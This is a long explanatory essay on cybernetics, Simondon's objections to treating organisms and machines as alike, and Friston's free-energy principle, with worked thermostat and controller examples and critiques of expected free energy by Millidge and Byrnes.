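# Friston's Free-Energy Principle and Levin's Continuum of Cognition: Do They Make Machines Agents?

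## What did cybernetics say organisms and machines share, and why did Simondon object?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in systems that regulate themselves, whether living or built. It developed in the United States in the 1940s among mathematicians, engineers and physiologists who found that the same kind of diagram could describe both a gun-aiming device and a reflex. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field, and the subtitle of his book *Cybernetics* (1948) gives its scope as "control and communication in the animal and the machine".

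Like cybernetics, two current frameworks describe cells, animals and machines in a single vocabulary. The free-energy principle, from the British neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats every lasting, distinct thing as if it were keeping a certain statistical quantity low. The continuum of cognition, from the American biologist Michael Levin, ranks systems by how an outsider can change their behaviour and by how large a goal they can pursue. Both bear on the current dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems are agents, meaning things that act for goals of their own.

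The dispute has a precedent in cybernetics. Some cyberneticians held that organisms and self-regulating machines are the same kind of system because feedback governs both. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989), who learned a great deal from cybernetics, rejected this claim, the cybernetic equivalence, in 1958.

### Negative feedback

A room thermostat works by negative feedback, in which the difference between a measured state and a target drives action that reduces the difference. If someone sets the dial to 20 degrees and the sensor reads 16, the thermostat turns on the heater until the reading reaches 20. If someone then opens a window and the reading drops, the heater starts again. The thermostat needs no information about the window, only the difference between the reading and the target, and an action that tends to reduce it.

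Most thermostats only switch on and off, but the logic is easier to follow in a unit that heats and cools in proportion to the gap. Suppose that at each step it makes a correction of *k* times the gap. Then:

next gap = (1 − *k*) × present gap

With *k* = 0.5, a gap of 4 degrees falls to 2, then 1, then 0.5. With *k* = 2.5, the unit overshoots. A room 4 degrees too cold becomes 6 degrees too warm, then 9 too cold, then 13.5 too warm. The gap shrinks toward zero only if *k* is between 0 and 2. So the same loop with the same target can steady a room's temperature or make it swing further each time, depending on *k*. A delay in the sensor's readings can have a similar effect.

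Bodies similarly sweat when too warm and shiver when too cold. The physiologist Walter Cannon had coined the word homeostasis for keeping certain variables, such as temperature, within a range despite disturbance. By that definition, a thermostat also achieves homeostasis, but for only one variable, the temperature of a room.

### The paper of 1943

Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow spent part of the war trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would extrapolate from tracking data to where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose as the closing of a gap. He and Bigelow developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, who had been Cannon's chief collaborator, in a seven-page philosophical paper that became the founding text of cybernetics.

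In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) studied an object only by its outputs, the changes it makes in its surroundings, and by how those outputs depend on its inputs. They called this approach behaviouristic, as opposed to a functional study, which examines the object's structure and internal organisation. They then divided behaviour into successively narrower classes. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", a phrase that philosophers soon attacked. Their examples of machines without intrinsic purpose were a roulette wheel, which is designed to be purposeless, a clock, which serves its owner's purpose but does not head for any final condition, and a gun, which can be fired at random. They considered a target-seeking torpedo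 intrinsically purposeful.

The torpedo is different because it receives feedback from its goal. Teleology, the explanation of behaviour by its end, had fallen into disrepute because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. The three authors removed this difficulty by defining teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by the current error, the difference between where the object is now and the final state that counts as its purpose. Because that error exists in the present, no future event has to cause the behaviour, and a fully deterministic machine can be teleological in this sense.

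The scheme is unclear about whether purpose requires feedback. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet they also listed purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast to be corrected once it has begun. They could reconcile the two claims only by requiring some signal from the goal at some time, which is a much weaker condition than a feedback loop.

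Their best evidence was clinical. If a machine steering towards a moving light overshoots, it corrects more strongly in the other direction. If it overshoots again, its swings grow, like those of the runaway thermostat, and it misses the light. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, shows no obvious disturbance at rest. But when the patient is asked to lift a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings in widening arcs as the glass gets close, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed from this similarity that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison was useful because it led from a machine to a hypothesis about the brain that physiologists could test.

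They also ranked behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows a source without predicting its path, while a cat runs to where the mouse will be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Some machines also predict and others do not, so the same analysis of behaviour applies to machines and organisms, however complex.

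But this similarity holds only for behaviour. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also compares how organisms and machines function, and there it reports "deep differences". Organisms consist largely of colloids and proteins, while machines are made of metal. The fastest nerve fibres carry about a thousand impulses a second, while electrical machines run at a million or more. A television receiver scans a picture point by point, like a retina with a single cone, whereas the human eye has some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working in parallel. These differences all concern material and engineering. The list omits the differences Simondon would insist on, which are how a thing came to have its organisation and whether it can alter it.

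### Analogy of operation, identity of kind

The cyberneticians made two claims that readers often confuse. The first is an analogy of operation, that the same error-correcting loop works in a torpedo and in an arm. The second is an identity of kind, that the torpedo and the arm's owner are the same sort of thing.

Wiener mostly treated organisms and machines as analogous, not identical. In 1950 he wrote that living individuals and some of the newer communication machines are parallel in how they use feedback to resist disorder. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) is similar, but it leaves open whether organisms and machines should always be studied by the same methods. That may depend, according to the paper, on whether one group has some unique quality that the other lacks, and no such quality had appeared "so far".

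In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch still drew only an analogy between the operations of organisms and machines. Both posed "a question of signals in closed paths", in which energy was immaterial and only information went round the circuit. By 1955 he was writing that organisms are not merely analogous to machines but are machines. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby came close to this view but committed himself to less. He took it as a working assumption that an animal is a determinate machine, whose physical state at each moment allows it only one next move, and then asked how such a machine could come to behave adaptively.

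The analogy between organisms and machines does not show that they are the same kind of thing. An example from Simondon illustrates this, though he uses it for another purpose. People call both a steam engine and a clockwork spring "engines" because both drive things, but the spring works more like a crossbow. An electric clock, too, works more like a doorbell than like a pendulum clock. Things that share a use or a visible effect may have quite different structures. It takes a further argument to show that "self-regulating system" is a better category than "engine".

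### What Simondon kept and what he refused

Simondon submitted two theses for his doctorate in 1958, *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* and *Individuation in Light of Notions of Form and Information*, which make up nearly all that he published in his lifetime. Both draw on cybernetics. *Technics as a Machine of Thought* describes him as taking a scheme of operation from one domain and applying it to others, without reducing the structure of one domain to that of another.

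In *Technical Mentality*, an essay published after his death, Simondon credits cybernetics with a scheme that helps explain regulation and its failures in living things, as well as the balance between predators and prey and the changing level of lakes. The scheme describes how things function without assuming anything about their nature, so applying it to both a lake and an animal doesn't imply that they are the same kind of thing. He adds that no such scheme explains everything about a domain.

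In "Genesis of the Technical Object", the opening chapter of *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, Simondon grants cybernetics the "immense merit" of being the first inductive study of technical objects. But he objects that it treated automata as a separate species, when there are only technical objects with more or less automatism. He also objects that it began by postulating that living beings and self-regulating machines are identical. He says that resemblances seen from outside prove nothing, and that what counts is the exchange of energy and information within the object and between it and its surroundings. This rules out using the behaviouristic method of 1943 to decide what kind of thing one is studying.

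Simondon was harsher about robots. *Extraits Simondon 2 pour cours technique* (Alombert, 2024) reproduces a passage in which he says that the robot does not exist, and is no more a machine than a statue is a living being. He also says that educated people, who would not credit the figures in a painting with a will, still talk of machines that threaten mankind as though the machines had souls.

Simondon's criticism is fair to McCulloch but overstates what Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote in 1943. They applied a uniform analysis only to the behaviour of organisms and machines, and left open whether the two differ in kind. Lamarre (2012), in *Humans and Machines*, reports that Simondon admired Wiener's theory but thought it dangerous because it tended to blur animals and machines. Such a tendency is about the most that the 1943 text supports. On Lamarre's reading, Simondon holds that organisms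 and machines are different, but not that they are two substances, one with a vital ingredient that the other lacks.

The difference lies in how each comes to be. Simondon calls the process by which an individual comes to be individuation. He calls a state metastable when it persists but holds unused potential, so that a small event can set off a new structure. The standard illustration, which Lamarre takes from the philosopher Muriel Combes, is water that has stayed liquid below its freezing point. It can stay that way, but if a speck whose structure matches that of ice falls in, the water freezes, with the crystal growing outward from the speck. The crystal came from the meeting of the speck with a liquid that still had energy to release, and neither contained the finished crystal beforehand.

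A crystal individuates only at its surface, while there is liquid left to feed it, and its interior is finished. Simondon holds that individuation in living things never finishes. Mills (2014), in *Gilbert Simondon*, connects this view to Simondon's objection to cybernetics. On Mills's account, Simondon thought cybernetics had repeated an old error, the idea that form is imposed from outside on passive matter, and that this error led to poor analogies between animals and machines.

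### Four tests

From the two theses one can draw four conditions that a living being meets and, according to Simondon, a machine does not:

1. The system goes on forming itself, where a machine owes its form to an inventor.
2. The system can change its own structure, and so change the problem it faces, where an automaton adjusts within terms that others have set.
3. The system keeps itself metastable and uses its homeostasis as a base for further development, where a regulator only holds its variables in range.
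4. Signals have meaning for the system itself, where a machine's signals have meaning only for a living interpreter.

In *Genesis of the Technical Object*, Simondon says a thing is artificial to the extent that people must intervene to keep it in existence, not because it was fabricated. Test 1 is therefore easy to misread as the claim that machines are made and organisms grow. His example is a greenhouse flower bred to produce only petals. Though natural in origin, the plant has become artificial because it sets no seed and gardeners have to propagate it by grafting.

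Machines can change in the opposite direction. The cooling fins on an early engine only cool it. On a later engine they also stiffen the cylinder head, so the head can be thinner and shed heat better. Without the fins, it would buckle under the pressure of the gas. Simondon calls this convergence of several functions in one structure concretization. He thinks a highly concretized machine comes so close to the way natural objects exist that scientists can study it inductively, as they would study something found in nature.

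Two differences remain between machines and living beings. First, Simondon says that machines only tend towards this inner coherence, while living beings have it from the start. Second, machines develop through people. Each line of machines begins with an act of invention, as the line of vacuum tubes with several electrodes began with the diode, and its big advances are reorganisations that come in leaps. He writes that all this progress presupposes an engineer who deliberately gives each part its several roles. Engineers, for example, turned the engine of 1910 into the engine of 1956. The test therefore depends on who or what does the forming and whether the forming continues, and a factory origin does not settle either question by itself.

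Keeping itself running does not make a machine equivalent to an organism either. In *Technical Mentality*, Simondon grants that any petrol engine can do this. It cannot start itself, but above a certain speed each phase of its cycle prepares the next. The engine maintains the cycle but does not make the parts that carry it out. Simondon calls a simple analogy between a technical object and a living thing "fallacious" because designers conceive the object from the beginning as something that people will test, repair and partly replace.

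Test 2 is the closest to Simondon's own wording. In the introduction to *Individuation in Light of Notions of Form and Information*, he says that both living beings and machines can solve problems by adapting, that is, by changing their relation to their surroundings. But a living being also solves problems by changing itself, inventing new internal structures. He draws a sharper contrast in the companion thesis, where he argues that no problems exist for a machine, only data that modulate how it works.

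Ashby's homeostat, a machine of the late 1940s, shows why the wording of test 2 matters. It had four interconnected units, each with a magnet and needle. When a needle strayed out of its safe range, a stepping switch kept changing that unit's wiring at random until the whole machine settled. The homeostat therefore changed its own structure, but only by searching a set of wirings that Ashby had fixed in advance. Each switch had 25 positions, which gives 25⁴, or 390,625, possible wirings. Ashby had also fixed the range that counted as safe. To pass test 2, a system must be able to revise what counts as a solution, not just select among structures that someone laid down in advance. How much more than selection is required is a matter of degree, and Simondon gives no way to measure it.

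In Simondon's account, a living being maintains its metastability while drawing on it. The usual short form of test 3, that homeostasis is not yet life because life is metastable, leaves this out. Supercooled water is also metastable, but it is not alive, and it uses up its metastability as it freezes. The short form also understates the role of homeostasis. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, Simondon criticizes Wiener for treating good homeostatic regulation as the final aim of a society, and replies that living things rely on their homeostases to develop and become something else. A tadpole, for example, regulates its inner chemistry throughout its change into a frog. A thermostat that held its room at exactly 20 degrees for a century would regulate perfectly but come no closer to passing test 3, because it would not develop.

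Test 4 rests on what Simondon says people do for machines. In lines reprinted by Crevoisier and Widmaier (2023) in *Dossier Simondon*, he describes the human being as an inventor of technical objects and as the living being who can solve problems of compatibility between machines. The introduction to the same thesis calls the human being the living interpreter of the machines. *Technical Mentality* explains this more plainly, in mechanical terms. A machine has separate inputs for energy and information. Nature can supply the energy, but people supply the information when they invent, build, adjust, learn to work and use the machine.

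As it stands, test 4 risks begging the question. If only a living interpreter can give signals meaning, then no machine can pass, and the test adds nothing to the word "living". Simondon has a better version, which he ties to memory. He says an event has meaning in relation to forms already present in whatever receives it, and a living being can change those forms. What a living being remembers becomes part of how it takes in the next thing, so content becomes code. He thought code and content stay separate in a machine. A tape that has stored one speech records the next exactly as it would have otherwise. This version of the test could be checked by looking inside a device, though the machines available to Simondon were tape recorders, relays and vacuum tubes.

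## What does the free-energy principle say, and is it more than feedback control?

According to Friston's principle, every lasting thing appears to keep a quantity called variational free energy low. This includes cells, brains and thermostats, all of which the cyberneticians also counted as feedback systems. For a thermostat, a short calculation shows that free energy is just the gap between a reading and a target. Friston and his colleagues argue that their framework also covers planning and curiosity, which a thermostat lacks. Their argument depends on a second quantity, expected free energy, and researchers disagree about whether that quantity follows from the principle.

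### From the cortex to anything that persists

Friston began in 2005 by proposing that the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, works by prediction. Some areas send out predictions of sensory input, other areas send back the errors, and the predictions improve. This was an ordinary scientific hypothesis, which could have turned out to be false.

Over the next few years he extended the idea to movement. An animal can correct a wrong prediction or move until it senses what it predicted. In 2013 he applied the mathematics to living things in general, and in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) to any system that keeps a steady pattern while energy flows through it. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues begin *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) by asking what properties something must have if it exists, in the sense of having characteristic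 states or behaviour.

The kind of claim changed along with the scope. Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, report that people have called the principle a postulate, a natural law, an imperative and an unfalsifiable principle. These labels conflict, since an experiment can refute a supposed natural law but not an unfalsifiable principle. The 2022 version is closer to a theorem than to a law, because it starts from a definition of what a thing is and works out what follows.

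### Surprisal and free energy

Surprisal measures how improbable an observation *y* is under a model:

surprisal = −ln p(*y*)

An observation with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprisal of 4.61. Surprisal measures improbability and doesn't require any feeling of surprise. It depends on whose model one uses, because being out of water is improbable for a fish and normal for a bird. A fish that keeps its average surprisal low stays in water, which keeps it alive.

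Calculating the surprisal of an observation *y* requires adding up the probabilities of all the ways *y* could have come about. A generative model supplies the terms of this sum by giving the probability p(*x*) of each hidden cause *x* before any observation, and the probability p(*y*|*x*) that the cause would produce *y*. The sum is easy to compute with two possible causes, but usually infeasible with thousands of interacting ones.

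Variational free energy, *F*, gets round the difficulty by using a provisional belief q(*x*) about the causes:

*F* = average, under q, of ln [q(*x*) / p(*x*, *y*)]

Everything in this formula is available, since it contains only the provisional belief and the model. A line of algebra turns it into a sum of two parts:

*F* = surprisal + divergence of q(*x*) from p(*x*|*y*)

Here p(*x*|*y*) is the correct belief after the observation, as given by Bayes' rule. The divergence (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero if the provisional belief equals the correct one and positive otherwise, so *F* can never be lower than the surprisal. Machine-learning researchers call −*F* the evidence lower bound.

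*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) teaches Bayes' rule with a medical test, which also shows how free energy combines surprisal and divergence. One person in a hundred has a disease. The test detects 95% of cases but also gives a positive result for 15% of healthy people. A positive result has a probability of 0.158, so its surprisal is 1.85. A doctor who takes the result to mean a 50% chance of disease has a free energy of 2.59, of which 0.74 is divergence. The correct figure is about 6%, and a doctor who believes that has a free energy of 1.85. No further change of belief can lower it, because the probability of the result stays the same.

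*F* also equals complexity minus accuracy, a split that becomes important for planning. Complexity is how far the belief has moved from where it stood before the observation, and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the observation. Minimising free energy therefore discourages any change in belief that adds more complexity than accuracy.

### The boundary, and the argument from persistence

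Friston uses the Markov blanket to define which system the model belongs to. A Markov blanket is a set of states that, once known, make a system's inside statistically independent of its outside. He divides all states into four groups. External states lie outside the system and internal states lie within it. The blanket between them consists of sensory states, which carry influences inwards, and active states, which carry them outwards.

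In a thermostat, the internal states are those of the control circuit, the sensory state is the thermometer's reading, and the active state is the heater's setting. The air, the window and the weather are external. Weather can affect the circuit only through the thermometer. Someone who already knows the reading and the setting learns nothing more about the circuit from checking the weather.

de Vries sets out the argument from persistence with three assumptions. The first is that every state changes through a regular tendency plus random noise. The second is that the long-run probability of finding the whole system in each state stays constant, although energy keeps flowing through it. The third is that there is a Markov blanket. Given the first two, a standard result divides the regular tendency into a part that leads to more probable states and a part that circulates without changing the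 probabilities. The blanket allows one to apply this to the internal and active states without tracking the external ones. It follows that internal and active states tend to drift towards lower surprisal.

"Probable" here means probable for that particular system. For example, a marble in a bowl on a shaking table spends most of its time near the bottom, so that is where it is least surprising to find it. After a jolt, it rolls back there. The marble therefore tends to reduce its surprisal, though it doesn't calculate anything. Living things differ from the marble in that they need a supply of energy to keep returning to their usual states.

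Because the internal states vary with the external ones, an observer can describe this drift as inference by treating each internal state as encoding a belief about the outside. De Vries acknowledges that the dynamics do not require this interpretation and that other translations from states into beliefs would also work. For an artificial agent, he calls the choice a design decision. The physics thus explains a tendency to return to habitual states, but calling those internal states beliefs is an interpretation. Friston and colleagues reach a similar result without the second assumption by assigning probabilities to whole paths instead of single states, but they too write that internal paths "look as if" they infer external ones. Whether blankets and models belong to the system or to its observer is a separate dispute.

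### Perception and action

Active inference is the account of perception and action as two ways of reducing free energy. If *m* is the system's current estimate, *a* its action and *y* its observation, the two rules are:

rate of change of *m* = −(slope of *F* with respect to *m*)

rate of change of *a* = −(slope of *F* with respect to *y*) × (effect of *a* on *y*)

Perception lowers *F* by changing the estimate, which removes divergence. Action lowers the same *F* by changing the observation. A doctor who has reached the correct belief can't lower *F* any further because the test result is fixed, but a system that can change what it observes still can.

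### A thermostat, worked in full

Suppose that a thermostat reads *y* = 16 degrees and "expects" 20. Its model has two parts. The room's temperature is probably near 20, with variance *s_x*, and the thermometer's reading is probably near the room's temperature, with variance *s_y*. A small variance means high confidence. If both distributions are bell-shaped, then with constants omitted:

*F* = (*y* − *m*)² / (2*s_y*) + (*m* − 20)² / (2*s_x*)

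The first term grows when the estimate departs from the reading, and the second when it departs from the expectation.

Let both variances be 1. If the estimate *m* is 16, it matches the thermometer but not the expectation, and *F* is 8. If *m* is 20, the reverse holds and *F* is again 8. The lowest *F* that perception can reach is 4, when *m* is 18, halfway between the two, and each term contributes 2.

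Now suppose the heater acts, and each extra unit on its setting raises the reading by one degree. By the second rule, the setting rises at a rate proportional to *m* − *y*, which starts at 2. When the reading reaches 18, the best estimate is 19, *F* is 1 and *m* − *y* has dropped to 1. At 20 degrees the estimate equals both the reading and the expectation, *F* is zero and the setting stops changing, so the heater stays on at the level that holds the room at 20.

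The variance *s_x* decides how much of the work falls to action. With *s_y* at 1 and a reading of 16:

| Variance of the expectation, *s_x* | Best estimate, *m* | Rate at which the setting rises |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 20 | Close to 4 |
| 1 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 1 |
| Very large | Close to 16 | Close to 0 |

In the last row the device is only a thermometer. It has no firm expectation, so its estimate follows the reading and the heater's setting doesn't change. In the first row the estimate stays at 20 whatever the reading, and the setting rises at a rate proportional to 20 − *y*. This is integral control, a standard engineering method in which the controller adds up the error over time and sets its output by the total. It copes well with an open window because the heater's setting keeps rising until the error is gone, then stays at the higher level.

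The rule for action can be written without the belief even when *s_x* is above zero. If the estimate settles quickly compared with the heater, substituting the best *m* into the rule gives a rate of (20 − *y*) / (*s_x* + *s_y*), which depends only on the reading, the target and a constant. If the controller also adjusts its setting once per step and the room responds at once, the rule is the feedback loop of the cybernetic thermostat, with *k* equal to 1 / (*s_x* + *s_y*). Variances of 1 give the *k* of 0.5 that steadied the room, and variances of 0.2 give the *k* of 2.5 that made its temperature swing more and more widely. In the second case, each correction is in the direction that lowers free energy, but it goes so far past the minimum that free energy rises at every step.

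So for this device, "minimising free energy" and "negative feedback" describe the same behaviour. The variances correspond to the gain *k*, and the expectation corresponds to the dial setting.

### The same result for industrial controllers

Baltieri and Buckley (2019) carried out the full version of this calculation in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller sets its output by adding three terms: one proportional to the present error, one to the error accumulated so far and one to the speed at which the error is changing. The accumulated term removes lasting offsets, and the speed term damps oscillation. More than 90% of controllers in industry are PID controllers or simpler versions without the derivative term.

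Baltieri and Buckley gave their controller a simple linear model of a quantity that returns to a target by itself. The controller observes the quantity, its rate of change and the rate of change of that rate. Free energy becomes a sum of squared prediction errors, each multiplied by a precision (one divided by a variance). They assumed that the controller gives its expectations far more weight than its sensor readings, and that the modelled quantity returns to its target almost instantly. They also assumed that action affects all three observations equally, which is physically wrong but good enough for control. Under these assumptions, the estimate goes to the target, as in the first row of the table, and the rule for action becomes the equation of a PID controller. The three gains, which engineers normally tune by hand or by rules of thumb, are the three precisions.

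They tested the scheme, without its derivative term, on a simulated car with a target speed of 10 km/h. After 150 seconds they applied an outside force, like a sudden wind, that the controller's model did not include. The car returned to its target speed after a short transition. They then let the controller adjust its own gains to reduce free energy, and compared 20 simulated cars with and without this tuning. The tuned cars accumulated less error after the disturbance, but their speed varied more and they became more sensitive to measurement noise.

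From this, Baltieri and Buckley conclude that PID control is a special case of active inference. The converse does not hold, since a richer generative model would give a controller that is not PID. Two surveys accept the result. *Predictive Coding* (2021) adds that it exposes assumptions engineers make implicitly when they use PID control, and *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) derives a similar equivalence for robot controllers in a limiting case. The tuning method also counts in the framework's favour, because it is a practical procedure that came from the free-energy description, not just a new name for what engineers already did.

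### The Watt governor

A year later two of the same researchers, with the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg, drew a much more sceptical lesson from similar mathematics. Their example was the governor that regulates a steam engine's speed. The engine turns a spindle that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve. This slows the engine, so the balls drop and the valve opens again. In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous as a system that regulates well without representing anything.

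Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, treated the governor as an agent that observes the angle of its arms and acts on the valve. The generative model takes two lines:

observed angle = hidden state + noise

rate of change of hidden state = −α × (hidden state − target angle) + noise

The constant α sets how fast the angle should return to its target. If α is very large, the estimate settles at the target, and action depends only on the difference between the observed and target angles. To complete the match, they set the precision of the observation to a ratio of two engine constants, one of which is the flywheel's inertia, and chose a convenient value for the effect of action. The rule for action then exactly equals the textbook equation for small changes in the engine's speed, partly because they chose the constants to produce it.

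Baltieri and colleagues therefore refuse to conclude that the governor contains a model, and they call looking for one inside it "a category mistake". The noise terms and α express the modeller's uncertainty and assumptions, and no physical part of the governor corresponds to them. They compare saying that a governor minimises free energy to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before it moves. They also point out that one could equally treat the engine as an agent that controls what it observes of the governor. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to identify agents with these equations, because the equations fit the engine as well as the governor.

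They conclude that virtually any system admits such a description, so it may explain little about cognition. They still value it as a common mathematical language for cybernetics, control theory, psychology and physics. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) offers a way to distinguish governors from brains. A governor is better thought of as being a model, from an observer's standpoint, while a brain may have one. The hypothesis that a brain has a model is justified if it yields new, testable predictions.

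A blunter preprint, *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, argues that "active inference" is just a new name for ordinary feedback control. Sympathetic researchers' own derivations support this charge for the thermostat, the governor and the PID controller. The charge fails for active inference as a whole only if the framework contains something these devices lack.

### Expected free energy

Planning is the obvious candidate. A thermostat responds to the reading it has now, but an active-inference agent of the more elaborate kind compares possible courses of action. For each one, it uses its generative model to predict what would happen and then calculates an expected free energy:

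expected free energy = expected cost − expected information gain

The expected cost is the average surprisal of the predicted observations under a distribution that gives the agent's preferred outcomes higher probability. The expected information gain is the average divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after it sees the outcome. This gain is subtracted from the expected cost, and the agent favours plans with a low total, so it seeks both preferred outcomes and information.

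A heating controller might assign a 50% probability to a window being open. It could heat the room immediately, with an expected penalty of 1.2, and learn nothing about the window. Or it could first check a reliable window sensor while the room cools further, with an expected penalty of 1.5. The sensor would settle whether the window is open, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. Subtracting this gain from the second plan's penalty gives 0.81, which is lower than 1.2, so the controller checks the window first.

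The simple thermostat would not benefit from this extra term. With both variances at 1, its reading yields an information gain of 0.35 whatever the heater does, so the term is the same for every plan and cannot affect the choice between them. Information-seeking makes a difference only if some actions are more informative than others and the system's model reflects this.

Researchers have built systems that meet both conditions. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston and his co-workers simulate an agent that looks around a scene for the most informative places. They call its behaviour fairly lifelike, "given a suitable generative model". Supporters still present such planning as a form of control. *A tale of two densities* describes the generative model itself as a control system, which an organism uses to choose the policies that keep it within the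 bounds of its kind. The reply to the charge of repackaging is therefore correct about these agents, because they do things that a thermostat cannot.

### Does planning follow from the principle?

Every persisting thing would in some sense be a planner if expected free energy followed from the principle. But if expected free energy is an addition, then it, rather than the principle, distinguishes a planner from a thermostat.

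The usual argument that it follows starts from the premise that all of an organism's states, including those that fix its plans, change so as to minimise free energy. The only consistent plan would then be one that minimises free energy in the future. Because future observations are unknown, the organism must minimise the free energy it expects.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, show that the last step does not lead where it is supposed to. They take the formula for variational free energy, move it to a future time and average it over the observations that the agent predicts. They call the result the free energy of the future. In the original formula, a change of belief counts as a cost, the complexity term. In the free energy of the future it still counts as a cost. In expected free energy, however, the sign is reversed, and a change of belief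 counts as a benefit. The exact relation is:

expected free energy = free energy of the future − expected information gain

For the heating controller, the free energy of the future restores the 0.69, so the plans score 1.2 and 1.5 and the controller heats the room without checking the window. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the drive to explore is present "by construction" and does not arise from extending free energy into the future. They also object that expected free energy is usually a lower limit on expected surprisal, so reducing it does not guarantee a cap on expected surprisal. Reducing variational free energy does cap surprisal, because variational free energy is an upper limit on it.

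They propose another objective, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires. This objective has a clearer justification and contains the same information-seeking term, so they are not objecting to exploration itself. They also note that their analysis treats time as a series of separate steps, and that the conclusions may differ in continuous time.

Friston's own derivations do use continuous time. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, he presents expected free energy as a corollary of the principle and as an upper bound on the surprisal of a future state. Millidge and colleagues respond that this derivation starts from another quantity, the Gibbs free energy, whose use as an objective then has to be justified. The later derivation by Friston and colleagues covers things whose internal and active states have no random fluctuations. They argue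 that the surprisal of the paths these things take can be written as expected cost minus expected information gain. They also sort things into kinds, and consider only some of these kinds apt for describing agents.

Even if this derivation is sound, it concerns how such things appear to behave. It does not show that any of them contains a list of plans or a way to compare plans, so a designer who wants a machine to plan still has to build these in.

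de Vries shows what else the designer has to put in. He obtains expected free energy by minimising ordinary free energy, so on his account planning needs no second principle. But first he adds two kinds of prior belief to the generative model. One kind encodes the outcomes that the agent prefers. The other, which he calls epistemic, favours plans that keep options open and future states that yield informative observations. The exploration that comes out of the calculation is the exploration that he put in as a prior. He also argues that expected free energy emerges from first principles when agents are nested inside larger agents, which would make these priors less arbitrary. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) describes the common version, with separate time steps, as two distinct minimisations, one of variational free energy for perception and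 one of expected free energy for choosing actions.

The better-supported view is that expected free energy is an additional model. It is compatible with the principle and useful to engineers, but a thing can persist and satisfy the principle without it, as the marble does.

### Byrnes's objection and the replies

A principle that is true of everything that lasts cannot by itself explain how any particular thing works. This is the central argument of *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (Byrnes, 2023). Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, accepts that the human cortex predicts its inputs and learns from its errors. That claim is informative because it could have been false. He objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain, including the circuits that regulate the heartbeat.

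He says the principle is a tautology that follows from premises such as homeostasis and bodily integrity, and that its supporters admit this. Anything that follows from the principle also follows from those premises without it. To test a bolder claim, that the principle implies organisms do a certain thing, he suggests trying to imagine a simple object with homeostasis that does not do it. For instance, an organism in a perfectly uniform environment would not need to learn about its surroundings. The principle would still apply to it, so the principle cannot imply that organisms learn.

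Byrnes thinks tautologies can be useful. Noether's theorem, which links each symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity, is also purely derived, and physicists constantly need it. He sees no such need for the free-energy principle, and sets a quiz to show why. What happens if a thermostat's spring is sticky? What if two thermostats control one heater, and it runs only when both call for heat? What if it runs when either does? What if the heater can start only once an hour?

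The answers are quick to work out in terms of feedback. A sticky spring makes the temperature swing more widely. Suppose two thermostats are set to 20 degrees and one hangs in a spot that is 2 degrees warmer. If the heater runs only when both call for heat, it stops when the cooler spot reaches 18. If it runs when either calls for heat, it stops when the cooler spot reaches 20 and the warmer one 22. To get the same answers from free energy, one would have to write a new generative model for each case, and would probably work out the answer first in order to write it.

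Byrnes also objects to the vocabulary. A computer that forecasts the weather predicts in the normal sense, because it produces a signal now that is meant to match a later one. A thermostat "predicts" 20 degrees only in the sense that it turns on the heater when the room is colder. Using one word for both hides the cortex's ability to predict in the normal sense, which a thermostat lacks. It also merges expecting with wanting, though people often expect what they do not want. The framework can separate these two better than Byrnes allows. Millidge and colleagues give their agent an accurate model for predicting and a biased one for what it desires, and de Vries also keeps preferences apart from predictions. But the objection does apply to the thermostat, whose single expectation of 20 degrees serves as both prediction and preference.

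Defenders of the principle have several replies to Byrnes. One is that Hamiltonian mechanics, a general formulation of the physics of motion, also applies to atoms and stars, and no one considers that a flaw. Byrnes answers that physicists encounter Hamiltonian mechanics whenever they solve practical problems. He adds that no physicist would say stars burn hydrogen as a consequence of Hamiltonian mechanics, while writers on free energy do make claims of that form about brains.

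Another reply is that intuitions from control engineering work well for devices that someone designed part by part, but less well for brains and trained neural networks, which nobody designed that way. A general vocabulary for goals and beliefs may help researchers compare such systems even when they work very differently inside. This is a reasonable hope, and the thermostat quiz does not count against it. Confirming it would require using the vocabulary to discover something that was hard to see without it.

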